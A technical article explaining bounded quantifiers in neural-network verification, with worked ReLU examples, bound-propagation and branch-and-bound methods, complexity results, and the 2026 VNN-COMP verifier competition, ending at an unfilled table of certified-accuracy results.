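# Bounded quantification in the formal verification of neural networks

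## Bounded quantifiers and claims about neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers want such proofs for networks in vehicles, avionics and medical diagnosis, where one wrong output can do serious harm and no test suite covers every input. The words "every input in" are a bounded quantifier, a "for all" that ranges over a limited set, and that set fixes what the proof guarantees. If its edges move, the same claim about the same network can turn from true to false. (Bounded quantification in programming-language type theory, where a type variable ranges over the subtypes of a given type, is a different notion.)

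### A trained network is a fixed function

A trained neural network, whose weights are fixed, is a function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to the results. The usual example of an activation function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

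Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to write on one line, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This argument holds for every pair of real numbers, with no bound at all. Trained networks rarely look so clean. Bollig's second example has the same layout and less obliging weights:

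N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is harder to see what N computes, but the three values Bollig lists suggest a slightly inaccurate maximum: N(3, 2) = 3.049, N(4, 9) = 9.026 and N(4, 93) = 92.79. The claim that the output is always within 0.1 of the larger input is false for real numbers in general, because the first two values fit it but the third is off by 0.21. To keep the claim, one would have to specify the inputs for which it holds.

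### Quantifiers with a limited range

Logic has two basic quantifiers. The formula ∀x P(x) means that P holds for all x, and ∃x P(x) means that there is at least one x for which P holds. Bounded quantifiers restrict x to a set D, and they are abbreviations:

∀x ∈ D, P(x) abbreviates ∀x (if x ∈ D then P(x))

∃x ∈ D, P(x) abbreviates ∃x (x ∈ D and P(x))

Because it uses "if", the first line does not restrict any x outside D. Replacing "if" with "and" would mean that every x lies in D. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) uses the same pair of definitions for real intervals, with u ≤ x ≤ v as the condition. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition.

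For N, the claim becomes true if D is the box in which both inputs lie between 1 and 10. Inside this box the first two hidden neurons always receive positive numbers, so only the third can switch between zero and non-zero and, by algebra, the error lies between −0.006 and 0.0624. If the lower limit is reduced from 1 to 0, the claim is false again, because N(10, 0) is 10.853.

If D is empty, every claim of the form "for all x in D" is true, since D contains no counterexample, and every "there is" claim over D is false. An engineer who enters the lower and upper limits of one input in the wrong order has described an empty region. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, can then correctly prove any "for all" claim about that region. An easy safeguard is to produce one input that lies inside the region, which shows that it isn't empty.

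How one proves a "for all" claim depends heavily on the kind of set it covers. When D is finite, the claim is a long "and" saying that P holds for the first member, and the second, and so on to the last, so a computer can check each member in turn. For example, a whole number n is prime when it exceeds 1 and is not the product of two smaller whole numbers, which a loop over the smaller numbers can check. But a finite set can still be too large to check this way. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 picture can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴.

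Unlike a finite domain, a bounded interval of real numbers, such as everything from 0 to 1, contains infinitely many points, so a loop cannot check them all. A proof has to treat whole ranges of values at once. Bounds are still useful for such intervals. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) showed that an algorithm can settle sentences with only bounded quantifiers over the reals if one accepts a small error margin. Other domains, such as all real numbers, all natural numbers or all finite texts, have no limit.

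A claim about a network can set three kinds of bounds. It can limit the values of the inputs, as the box for N does. It can limit the length of the input. N always takes two numbers, but recurrent networks and the transformers behind language models read sequences of varying length. Over a finite alphabet, even one with two letters, there are finitely many sequences of up to n symbols but infinitely many sequences in total. It can also limit the number of steps when the network runs repeatedly and each output becomes the next input, as when a network controls a machine.

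One formula can hold more than one of these bounds. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study the question

∃x ∈ Init, ∃t ≤ T: applying N to x, t times in a row, gives a point in Acc

Here Init is a region of starting points and Acc is a region of outcomes, such as unsafe ones. The quantifier over x ranges only over the input region, so a result does not cover inputs just outside it. Similarly, T limits the number of steps covered. A proof that a controller stays safe for 50 steps does not establish that it is safe at step 51, however large the set of starting points.

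### Local robustness

For many of the properties people care about most, nobody knows how to write P down. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. To call it correct in a mathematical sense, we would need a formula for when a picture shows a dog, and such a formula would probably make the network unnecessary. Local robustness avoids the problem by comparing inputs with one chosen input.

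Take a classifier with m outputs, one score per label, which assigns the label with the highest score. Choose an input a, let k be the label that the network assigns to a, and choose a small positive number ε. In the form that Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give it, with slightly different letters, local robustness at a is

∀x (if ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε then, for every label i other than k, N(x)ₖ − N(x)ᵢ > 0)

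The expression ‖x − a‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number, so the input region is a box centred on a with sides of length 2ε. If grey levels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, each pixel of a picture can shift independently by up to about 5 of the usual 255 steps. The formula contains two bounded quantifiers. The one over x ranges over the infinitely many points in this box, while the one over i ranges over a short list of rival labels, which a verifier can check one at a time. The chosen input a is a constant with no quantifier, so each picture needs its own proof.

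Definitions of k differ. Ren and colleagues use the label that the network assigns to a. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use the correct label. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies a correctly. If it misclassifies a, the first definition allows a proof that the network is robustly wrong, while under the second the claim is false at a itself.

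### From proof to the search for a counterexample

The negation laws for quantifiers, which *Quantificational Logic* states in textbook form, turn "not for all" into "there is one for which not". Applied to a bounded quantifier, they keep the bound. To deny "for all x, if x is in D then P(x)" is to assert that some x is in D and lacks P. Therefore

∀x ∈ D, P(x) is true exactly when no x ∈ D makes P(x) false.

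An x in D that makes P false is a counterexample. For local robustness, a counterexample is a point within ε of the input a at which some label other than k scores at least as high as k. Proving the property is equivalent to showing that no counterexample exists, and verifiers generally work on the problem in that second form.

This shapes how engineers write their queries. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new version of the field's common query language. A query is a list of assertions about a network's inputs and outputs. It has no quantifier signs, but it stands for a single existential question, whether some input makes all the assertions true. The solver either returns such an input or answers "unsatisfiable", so the engineer has to assert the outputs that must *not* occur. For N on the box from 1 to 10, the query would contain the four limits on the inputs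 and the assertion that the output lies more than 0.1 away from the larger input. "Unsatisfiable" would then mean that the output is always within 0.1 of the larger input on that box. If the engineer asserts the desired outputs by mistake, "unsatisfiable" means that the network never produces them in the region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find the parts of a network that account for its behaviour, but it also states the verification problem as a search for an input whose output meets an "unsafe" specification.

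Testing also looks for counterexamples, but only among the inputs that somebody tries. Although one failure refutes a "for all" claim, passing tests don't prove it unless they exhaust D, because, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin put it, a test verifies one specific input vector. For the network N on the box from 0 to 10, the inputs that break the 0.1 claim form a thin wedge near x₂ = 0 that covers 3.8% of the area. Ten random test points all miss the wedge about two times in three, though a few hundred would almost certainly hit it. A network that takes pictures has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and its failures can occupy so small a share of the volume that random sampling would practically never find them.

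### Sound, complete, decidable, NP-complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the trade-off between speed and completeness in practice. Fast methods compute outer bounds on the network's possible outputs and return "unknown" when those bounds are too loose to confirm the property. Complete methods go on to split the problem into smaller cases, but real runs have a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it first returns neither a proof nor a counterexample.

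Decidability, unlike soundness and completeness, is a property of a class of questions rather than of a program. A class is decidable if a single algorithm always stops with the right answer for every question in it. Questions about a feedforward ReLU network, meaning one without loops, are decidable when linear inequalities describe both the input region and the forbidden outputs. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so K of them allow at most 2ᴷ combinations, and within each combination the whole network is linear. An algorithm can in principle check every combination, which means eight cases for N and could mean about 10³⁰¹ for a network with a thousand ReLUs.

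Nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth in every case. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and is as hard as anything in it. All known methods for such questions can take exponential time. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so a fast method for one would yield fast methods for all.

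Verification of ReLU networks belongs to this family. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the result to the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, which translated 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into questions about networks. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied a step missing from an earlier argument and showed that the hardness holds for networks with ReLU activations only. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists, and checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network. Deciding whether the property holds throughout the region is coNP-complete, and no known form of evidence that it holds is always so short. A user can therefore confirm a reported failure quickly, while a reported proof may rest on millions of cases that only another program can recheck.

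The bound on steps can matter more than the size of the network. Bournez and colleagues proved that for repeated ReLU networks only four neurons wide, deciding whether some start reaches Acc within T steps is NP-complete when running time is measured against T itself. Without a limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

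NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The P versus NP question, whether fast methods for NP-complete problems exist, was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes they do not, but adds that solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

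## Proving a property for every point of a bounded region

To prove a property for every point of a box, a verifier computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. If every output within those limits satisfies the specification, the property holds throughout the box. The limits are often looser than the output's actual range, and most of the effort in verification goes into tightening them.

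A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first term equals x and the second is zero. If x is negative, the first is zero and the second equals −x. So y is the distance of x from zero. The task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. This is true because y never exceeds 1 on that interval.

### Interval bounds

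The method that needs the least computation passes a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes each input at its upper limit if the weight is positive and at its lower limit if the weight is negative. For the lower limit, it does the opposite. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

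In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately even though both receive the same x. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 for the first ReLU and −1 for the second.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the same loss without any ReLUs. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two intervals gives a range from −4 to 4, although the sum is 2a, which stays between −2 and 2. Each further layer can multiply the error, so interval bounds on deep networks are often useless.

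### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z throughout, and if u is at most 0, it returns zero throughout. Such a ReLU is stable. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

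The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. On the interval from −1 to 1 it is (z + 1)/2. Using it for both ReLUs in the example gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the claim is proved for the whole interval in one step.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends CROWN, a method that does this for networks with many layers. CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. This gives a single linear function that bounds the output. Its largest or smallest value over a box is easy to calculate, because it occurs with each input at one of its two limits. The lines require l and u for every hidden neuron, so the verifier has to bound the earlier layers first, and loose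 limits there produce loose lines in later layers.

The upper line leaves nothing to choose, but the slope α of the lower line is free. It matters whenever a ReLU enters with a minus sign. Take a second function on the same interval:

g = ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from −1 to 1, g stays at 0, climbs to 1 and stays there, so the claim g ≤ 1.1 is true. Replacing the first ReLU with its upper line and the second with its lower line gives

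g ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − ½)

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side has a maximum of 1.5, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.75, the x terms cancel and the bound drops to 1.125, the tightest these lines allow. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses a gradient-based search to tighten such bounds, a method known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can leave the bound looser but still sound.

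### Branch and bound

Even with the best α, the bound on g is above 1.1, so the relaxation alone can't prove the claim. A verifier can instead split the interval at ½ and bound g on each part separately. If x is at most ½, the second ReLU returns zero and the first returns at most 1. If x is at least ½, both ReLUs are stable and g is (x + ½) − (x − ½), which equals 1. So g ≤ 1 on both parts, which proves the claim.

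Splitting the range at x = 0 also lets interval bounds prove that y ≤ 1, because on each side one ReLU returns zero and the other returns at most 1. A split at 0.8 would leave an interval bound of 1.8 for y on the part from −1 to 0.8, and the verifier would have to split again.

Branch and bound turns this into an algorithm. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, first reduce every specification to the form "F(x) is positive for all x in the box", where F is the network with a few extra layers on top. For y ≤ 1.5 one can take F = 1.5 − y. For local robustness, F is the smallest margin by which the chosen label beats a rival. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled parts, which at first contains only the whole box, and repeats these steps:

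1. Take a part from the list and split it.
2. Compute a lower bound on F for each piece, and discard every piece whose bound is positive.
3. Evaluate F at some actual points. If F is zero or negative at one of them, stop and report that point as a counterexample.
4. Put the remaining pieces back on the list. If the list is empty, the property is proved.

Verifiers commonly split in one of two ways. The first is to halve the range of an input, which gives two smaller boxes on which the verifier can recompute all its bounds. This works well for networks with few inputs but is impractical for images. In a 28 by 28 image, halving the range of one pixel changes little, and halving the range of all 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The second is to split on an unstable ReLU, with one case for z ≥ 0 and one for z < 0, so that the ReLU is linear in each case. Once the verifier has split on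 every unstable ReLU, a standard algorithm for linear problems can settle each remaining case, so the procedure is complete. In the example, cutting at x = 0 makes both kinds of split at once.

The number of cases can double with every level of splitting. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers slow this growth by tightening the bounds after each split, which can make other ReLUs stable without splitting on them. The choice of which ReLU to split also affects the number of cases. Ren and colleagues treat this choice as a separate component of the algorithm, and Bunel and colleagues designed a quick estimate of how much each possible split would improve the bound.

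In practice, tightening the bounds can greatly reduce the number of splits needed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Proving one property for 41 of these networks took about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing in total. The paper reports that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the tightened bounds to fix the rest as active or inactive.

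### Why wider boxes are harder

On the interval from 0.2 to 0.4, both ReLUs in y are stable, and interval bounds give the exact maximum, 0.4. Moving the lower end to −0.1 makes both unstable, and the bound rises to 0.5 although the true maximum is still 0.4. On the interval from −1 to 1, the bound is 2 and the true maximum is 1.

Linear bounds also get looser as the interval from l to u widens. At z = 0, the upper line lies above the ReLU by −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 5 on the interval from −10 to 10. This gap widens the ranges computed for the next layer, where more ReLUs may then become unstable and add more error.

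The verifier can compensate by splitting the problem into cases, but each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations. The approximate maximum function N has three ReLUs, which receive 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ and 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂. If both inputs lie between 1 and 10, one ReLU is unstable and there are two combinations. Reducing the lower limit to 0 makes two ReLUs unstable, giving four combinations, and reducing it to −1 makes all three unstable, giving eight. For local robustness, a larger ε widens the range of every input at once. Bunel and colleagues tested the same networks at several values of ε and found that the difficulty of verification depended on ε as well as on the network's size.

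Some methods that preceded Reluplex considered only regions so small that each ReLU was either active throughout the region or inactive throughout it. The network is linear in such a region, so verification is easy, but the guarantee covers very little of the input space.

### Exact encodings

Instead of approximating the ReLUs, one can describe them exactly and pass the whole question to a general-purpose solver. There are two main kinds. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true and false with arithmetic. It accepts a ReLU as an if-then-else statement, "if z ≥ 0 then z, else 0". A mixed-integer programming solver accepts linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output a, Bunel and colleagues give the encoding

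a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0. So δ indicates whether the ReLU is active. To verify y ≤ 1.5, an engineer would write these four inequalities for each of the two ReLUs, add −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and search for a solution with y > 1.5. No such solution exists, so y ≤ 1.5 for every x in that interval.

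Exact encodings and relaxations are closely related. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, combining the last two inequalities gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line again. Mixed-integer solvers typically solve this easier problem first and then split on the δ variables, so they also use branch and bound.

This is also why tight limits matter even for an exact method. With l = −1000 and u = 1000, the encoding would still be correct, but its relaxation would allow a to be as large as (z + 1000)/2, which barely constrains it. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant in place of l and u when they compared solvers in 2017. They gave each solver eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour timeout. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three within a second or so and timed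 out on the rest, all of which required case splitting. The large constant may have contributed to Gurobi's timeouts.

Reluplex, which solved all eight queries, uses an exact description but postpones splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with the same equations as y, asking for an x between 0 and 1 with y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which requires the first ReLU to output 0.5 although its input is still 0. It repairs this by raising the input to 0.5, which then requires setting x to 0.5 and the other ReLU's input to −0.5. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting.

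For a query with no solution, such as y > 1.5 on the interval from −1 to 1, the repairs cannot succeed. Reluplex splits on a ReLU after repairing it five times, and here one split is enough to rule out both cases.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues offered a proof that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of the argument and gave a full proof.

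One half shows that the problem is in NP. This requires evidence that can be checked quickly, and Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself. But inputs are real numbers, and their proof did not rule out that every counterexample might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list that marks each ReLU as active or inactive. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so the list can be checked by solving one linear program, a set of linear inequalities, for which fast algorithms exist.

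If the claim about the example were y ≤ 0.5, which is false, the evidence would be "first ReLU active, second inactive". The linear program then requires 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = x and y > 0.5, and x = 1 is a solution. For the true claim y ≤ 1.5, all four lists of active and inactive ReLUs lead to linear programs with no solution. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, cite a standard theorem that a linear program with a solution has one that can be written in limited space. A short counterexample therefore exists whenever there is any counterexample, but showing this also requires the argument about active ReLUs.

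The other half, the translation of 3-SAT into a question about a network, shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not C" becomes 1 − c. For the clause above, the expression

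ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

is a penalty. It is 0 if at least one of the three parts is true and 1 if all of them are false.

The difficulty is that inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Consider the contradictory formula with the two clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A". At a = ½ both penalties are zero, as if the formula were true. The network needs a part that detects such values. Katz and colleagues proposed one, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every input between 0 and 1, so it excludes nothing. Their replacement is

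ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)

This function is the running example shifted right by ½. On the interval from 0 to 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.

For a formula with n variables, let the network's output be the sum of these n terms minus all the clause penalties. The output is at most n/2, with equality exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the bounded claim "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below n/2" is true exactly when the formula is contradictory. In the one-variable example, the output never exceeds 1/6, so the claim is true. A verifier that could check all such claims quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

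The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains hard even if the network's weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Alsmann and colleagues proved that it is still NP-complete for networks that use fixed-width arithmetic, which has limited precision, as computer arithmetic does.

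The 3-SAT construction uses one input for every variable, but verification can be easier when the number of inputs is small. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, studied how verification time grows with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane, and 1,000 lines divide a plane into at most 500,501 regions. The network is linear in each region, so the property can be checked with about half a million linear programs instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For one hidden layer, the running time of their algorithm is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the limit on the number of regions is almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Deep networks can also have far more linear regions for the same number of neurons,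 so the result does not directly apply to them.

### How α,β-CROWN combines the parts

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs), and it placed first in the field's 2026 competition. It begins by computing linear bounds for the whole region and tuning the slopes α. If the resulting lower bound on F is positive, the property is proved without any splitting. Otherwise it splits the region and bounds the pieces in the same way. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

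When the two methods are combined, splitting on a ReLU may not tighten the bounds, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) also describes. Each case comes with a constraint, such as "the input of this neuron is negative", but plain bound propagation cannot use that constraint when bounding the rest of the network. Older verifiers passed the constraints to a linear programming solver, which can use them but is slow and hard to run on a GPU.

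The β in the name refers to a solution that takes less computation. When the second ReLU in g is inactive, x ≤ ½. A verifier could shorten the interval here, but a constraint on a neuron deep inside a network does not usually correspond to a smaller box of inputs. So suppose that the verifier still uses the whole interval from −1 to 1. The second ReLU is now zero, and the upper line for the first gives g ≤ 0.75(x + 1), which can be as large as 1.5, a worse bound than the 1.125 from before the split.

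In this case, however, ½ − x is never negative. Adding any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound therefore leaves a valid upper bound:

g ≤ 0.75(x + 1) + β(½ − x), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 0.75 the x terms cancel, and the bound is 1.125. If the verifier also uses the constraint to narrow the range of the first ReLU's input to [−0.5, 1], the upper line becomes ⅔(x + 1). With β = ⅔ the bound is then exactly 1, which settles this case.

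α,β-CROWN gives each split neuron its own β and tunes all the β values together with the α values by gradient steps. As with α, every permitted choice is sound. Some combinations of splits contradict each other and contain no points at all, and tuning β lets the verifier discard many of them. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound with linear programming.

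The current version has additional features, which its developers list in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible values the relaxation allows. For small networks, it can compute the limits l and u by bound propagation and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. It also handles functions other than ReLU, such as sigmoid and sine, by enclosing them between lines in a similar way.

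### Using several GPUs

Bound propagation needs a lot of memory because the GPU must hold both the network's weights and the coefficients of all the linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. In June 2026 they adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load, and tested both on two GPUs.

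Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound coefficients between the GPUs. For the layer above, it cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The bounds are less precise, however, because the implementation uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons to limit communication between the GPUs. The resulting errors grow with depth. In tests on networks with layers of 256 neurons, the bounds for the shallowest network matched those from a single GPU almost exactly, while those for the deepest were off by more than 700. The bounds for the deepest network were still sound, but bounds that loose would rarely be enough to prove a property.

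Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs. Each GPU assembles the full weights of a layer just before using them and frees the memory afterwards. The calculations do not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% for wide networks.

That saving disappeared once the verifier began to split, because branch and bound needs a separate set of α slopes for each piece in the batch. These slopes soon take up far more memory than the weights. For one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, they occupied about 1.5 gigabytes, and using a second GPU slightly increased the peak memory on each. So far, the technique mainly helps with networks that are too wide for one GPU and whose properties need no splitting. It does not reduce the number of cases. The proposed next steps are to divide the slopes between GPUs, and to divide the pieces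 to gain speed.

### What the answers mean

One of a verifier's four possible outcomes is "proved", which means that the specification holds at every point of the region, provided that the verifier is correct and rounding has not affected the result.

A result of "counterexample found" comes with a specific input. When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers accept that the property is violated only if the tool reporting the violation has supplied a valid counterexample. A single counterexample does not show how much of the region violates the property.

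"Unknown" is no evidence against the property. Interval bounds give this answer for y ≤ 1.5, although the claim is true.

A timeout also leaves the question open. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 41 ACAS Xu networks, but their verifier timed out on four others. After a timeout, the property is still proved on every piece that branch and bound has discarded, and the lowest bound among the remaining pieces is a valid lower bound on F over the whole region.

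## What verifiers achieve, and how rounding affects the proof

Every year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has measured how many properties verifiers can prove or refute within a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report on the seventh edition, which ended in Lisbon in July 2026. The two leading tools settled more than 90% of its cases. However, many of the proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers running the network round the result of almost every operation.

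### The 2026 competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification with its input region, and a timeout. The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150 points, so a tool needed fifteen correct answers to make up for one mistake. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

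The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list only 16 benchmarks for the main track a year earlier. The 2026 results of the four leading tools, and of a deliberately basic one called SuperSimple, were:

| Tool | Settled | Proved | Refuted | Share of 3,373 |
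|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple runs a standard gradient-based search for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so on these benchmarks branch and bound helps mainly with finding proofs.

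The percentages depend on the choice of instances. Almost a third of the instances, 1,080, come from one benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs, and both leading verifiers settled all of them. Without that benchmark, the winner's share falls to 90.9%. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, though it made several harder by removing instances that simple linear bounds could prove.

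Vibecheck, which placed second, is largely the work of an AI model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as linear bounds with tuned slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as possibly new. Unlike the winner, it received no penalty for an incorrect answer in the main track.

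Verifiers have clearly improved since 2017 on the oldest benchmark, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Its 186 instances originally took from seconds to days to run, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The input regions vary as much as the networks do. One benchmark uses the whole square in which both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Another, MetaRoom, concerns a classifier of indoor objects seen by a moving camera. The leading verifiers proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the regions cover only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which a robot's camera would exceed almost at once.

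### Why parameter count does not measure difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. The vision transformers in another benchmark have only about 70,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs, but the same tool proved only 123 of their 200 instances and settled none of the others.

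The input region is part of the explanation. Some VGG-16 instances let only one pixel change. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture, so changing one pixel doesn't affect the inputs of nearly all these neurons. Other VGG-16 instances let every pixel change, but the size of the change also matters, since a small enough change leaves most ReLUs stable. In the transformer benchmark, every colour value can change by 1/255, about one grey level.

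How tightly a verifier can bound a network also depends on the network's operations. A ReLU network multiplies changing values only by fixed weights, and a single split makes an unstable ReLU exactly linear. A transformer multiplies changing values by each other, and its attention layers also use exponentials and division. These functions are curved, so each split reduces the error of linear bounds but never eliminates it.

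The comparison does not control for time limits or the difficulty of the instances. The VGG-16 instances had an average time limit of 20 minutes, against 100 seconds for the transformers, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the instances that were easy to prove. Even so, a parameter count leaves out the region, the kinds of operation and the number of unstable neurons, all of which affect how many cases a verifier has to consider.

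### Certified accuracy

Local robustness concerns one picture at a time. To summarize it for a whole network, researchers use certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that the label stays the same everywhere within ε. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test pictures that the network classifies correctly.

Certified accuracy depends on training as well as on the verifier. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong label. This tends to make networks easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

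| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
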